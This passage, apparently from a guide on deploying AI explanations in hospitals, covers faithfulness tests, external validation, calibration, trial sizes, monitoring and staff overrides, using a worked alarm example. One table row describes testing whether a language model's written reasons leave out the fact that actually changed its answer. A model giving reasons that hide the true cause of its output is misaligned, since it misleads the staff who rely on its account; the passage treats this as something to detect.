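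The hospital should also compare the heatmap with other ways of sorting the alarms. The model's own risk score or a second test might work better. If all 135 patients had a second test with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, and its errors were unrelated to the model's, about 38 ill patients and 9.5 healthy ones would test positive. The share of ill patients would rise to 80% among those who tested positive, and the test would miss two ill patients, as in the third row. Explaining the alarms cannot help the ten ill patients for whom the model raised no alarm.

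### Evidence to collect before and after deployment

A hospital or bank that wants to show explanations to its staff should first write down the question the explanations are meant to answer. If it cannot name one, it has little reason to show them. When the question is which alarms to doubt, the relevant evidence is a comparison of true and false alarms. When a customer wants to know what to contest, the bank needs a counterfactual that it has checked by rerunning the model.

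The explanation then needs a faithfulness test that suits the architecture, on the deployer's own model and data:

| Model | Suitable test | Result that counts against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Image transformer | Mask the highest-ranked patches inside the attention calculation | The prediction changes no more than after masking random patches |
| Graph network with a post-hoc explainer | Remove random selections of edges inside and outside the explanatory subgraph, keeping the graph realistic | Edges inside the subgraph matter no more than those outside |
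| Self-explaining graph network | Keep the selected subgraph and vary the rest of the graph | The prediction changes |
| Graph transformer | Alter edges, positional encodings and attention separately | Most of the effect comes from a part that the explanation leaves out |
| Language model that writes reasons | Change a decisive fact or add a misleading hint | The answer changes, but the reasons do not mention the cause |

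The deployer should also check whether the explanation is stable under changes that should not matter, such as a slightly different crop of the scan or another reasonable baseline. If the prediction stays the same but the highlighted region moves from the lesion to the chest wall, staff should not treat either region as the reason for the prediction.

External validation means testing the model on patients from places that did not supply its training data. The results should be separate for each important subgroup, and each subgroup has to be large enough for a precise estimate. Even with 200 ill patients, a measured sensitivity of 80% is accurate only to within about 6 points, and at a prevalence of 5%, finding 200 ill patients requires testing about 4,000 people from that subgroup. For rare groups, it may be best to tell staff that the model's performance is unknown.

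The model's probabilities should be calibrated, which means that about 30% of patients given a 30% risk should turn out to be ill. Calibration can fail when a model moves to a new setting. In the alarm example, 30% of alarms are correct. At a clinic where only 2% of patients are ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only 14% would be correct. A model that still reported a 30% risk for each alarm would overstate the risk by a factor of about two.

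The next step is a trial of clinicians' decisions that includes a prediction-only group, like the better experiments described earlier. Such a trial needs many wrong predictions. Suppose clinicians override 40% of wrong predictions without explanations, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% with explanations. By the usual formula, each group needs about 385 decisions on wrong predictions. The model in the alarm example is wrong about 105 of 1,000 patients, so each group would have to judge about 3,700 ordinary cases, and more if the same clinicians judge many of them. Researchers can reduce this number by including extra wrong predictions, but clinicians may then become more suspicious than they would be in practice.

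The hospital has to keep monitoring the model after deployment. If the model usually raises 135 alarms per 1,000 patients and the rate climbs to 200, the patients, the scanner or the software may have changed. The hospital would not find the ten missed patients by checking only the alarms, so it also needs to follow up at least a sample of the 865 patients who did not trigger an alarm. The European Union has asked the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

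Staff also need the right to override the model, and the time and authority to do so. Article 14 will require providers to make overriding possible, but a nurse with two minutes per patient may still accept every alarm. The hospital should record each override and what happened to the patient. Suppose 30% of all alarms are for patients who prove to be ill, and staff dismiss 30 alarms because the explanations look wrong. If 9 of those 30 patients later prove to be ill, which is also 30%, the explanations have not helped staff choose which alarms to dismiss.
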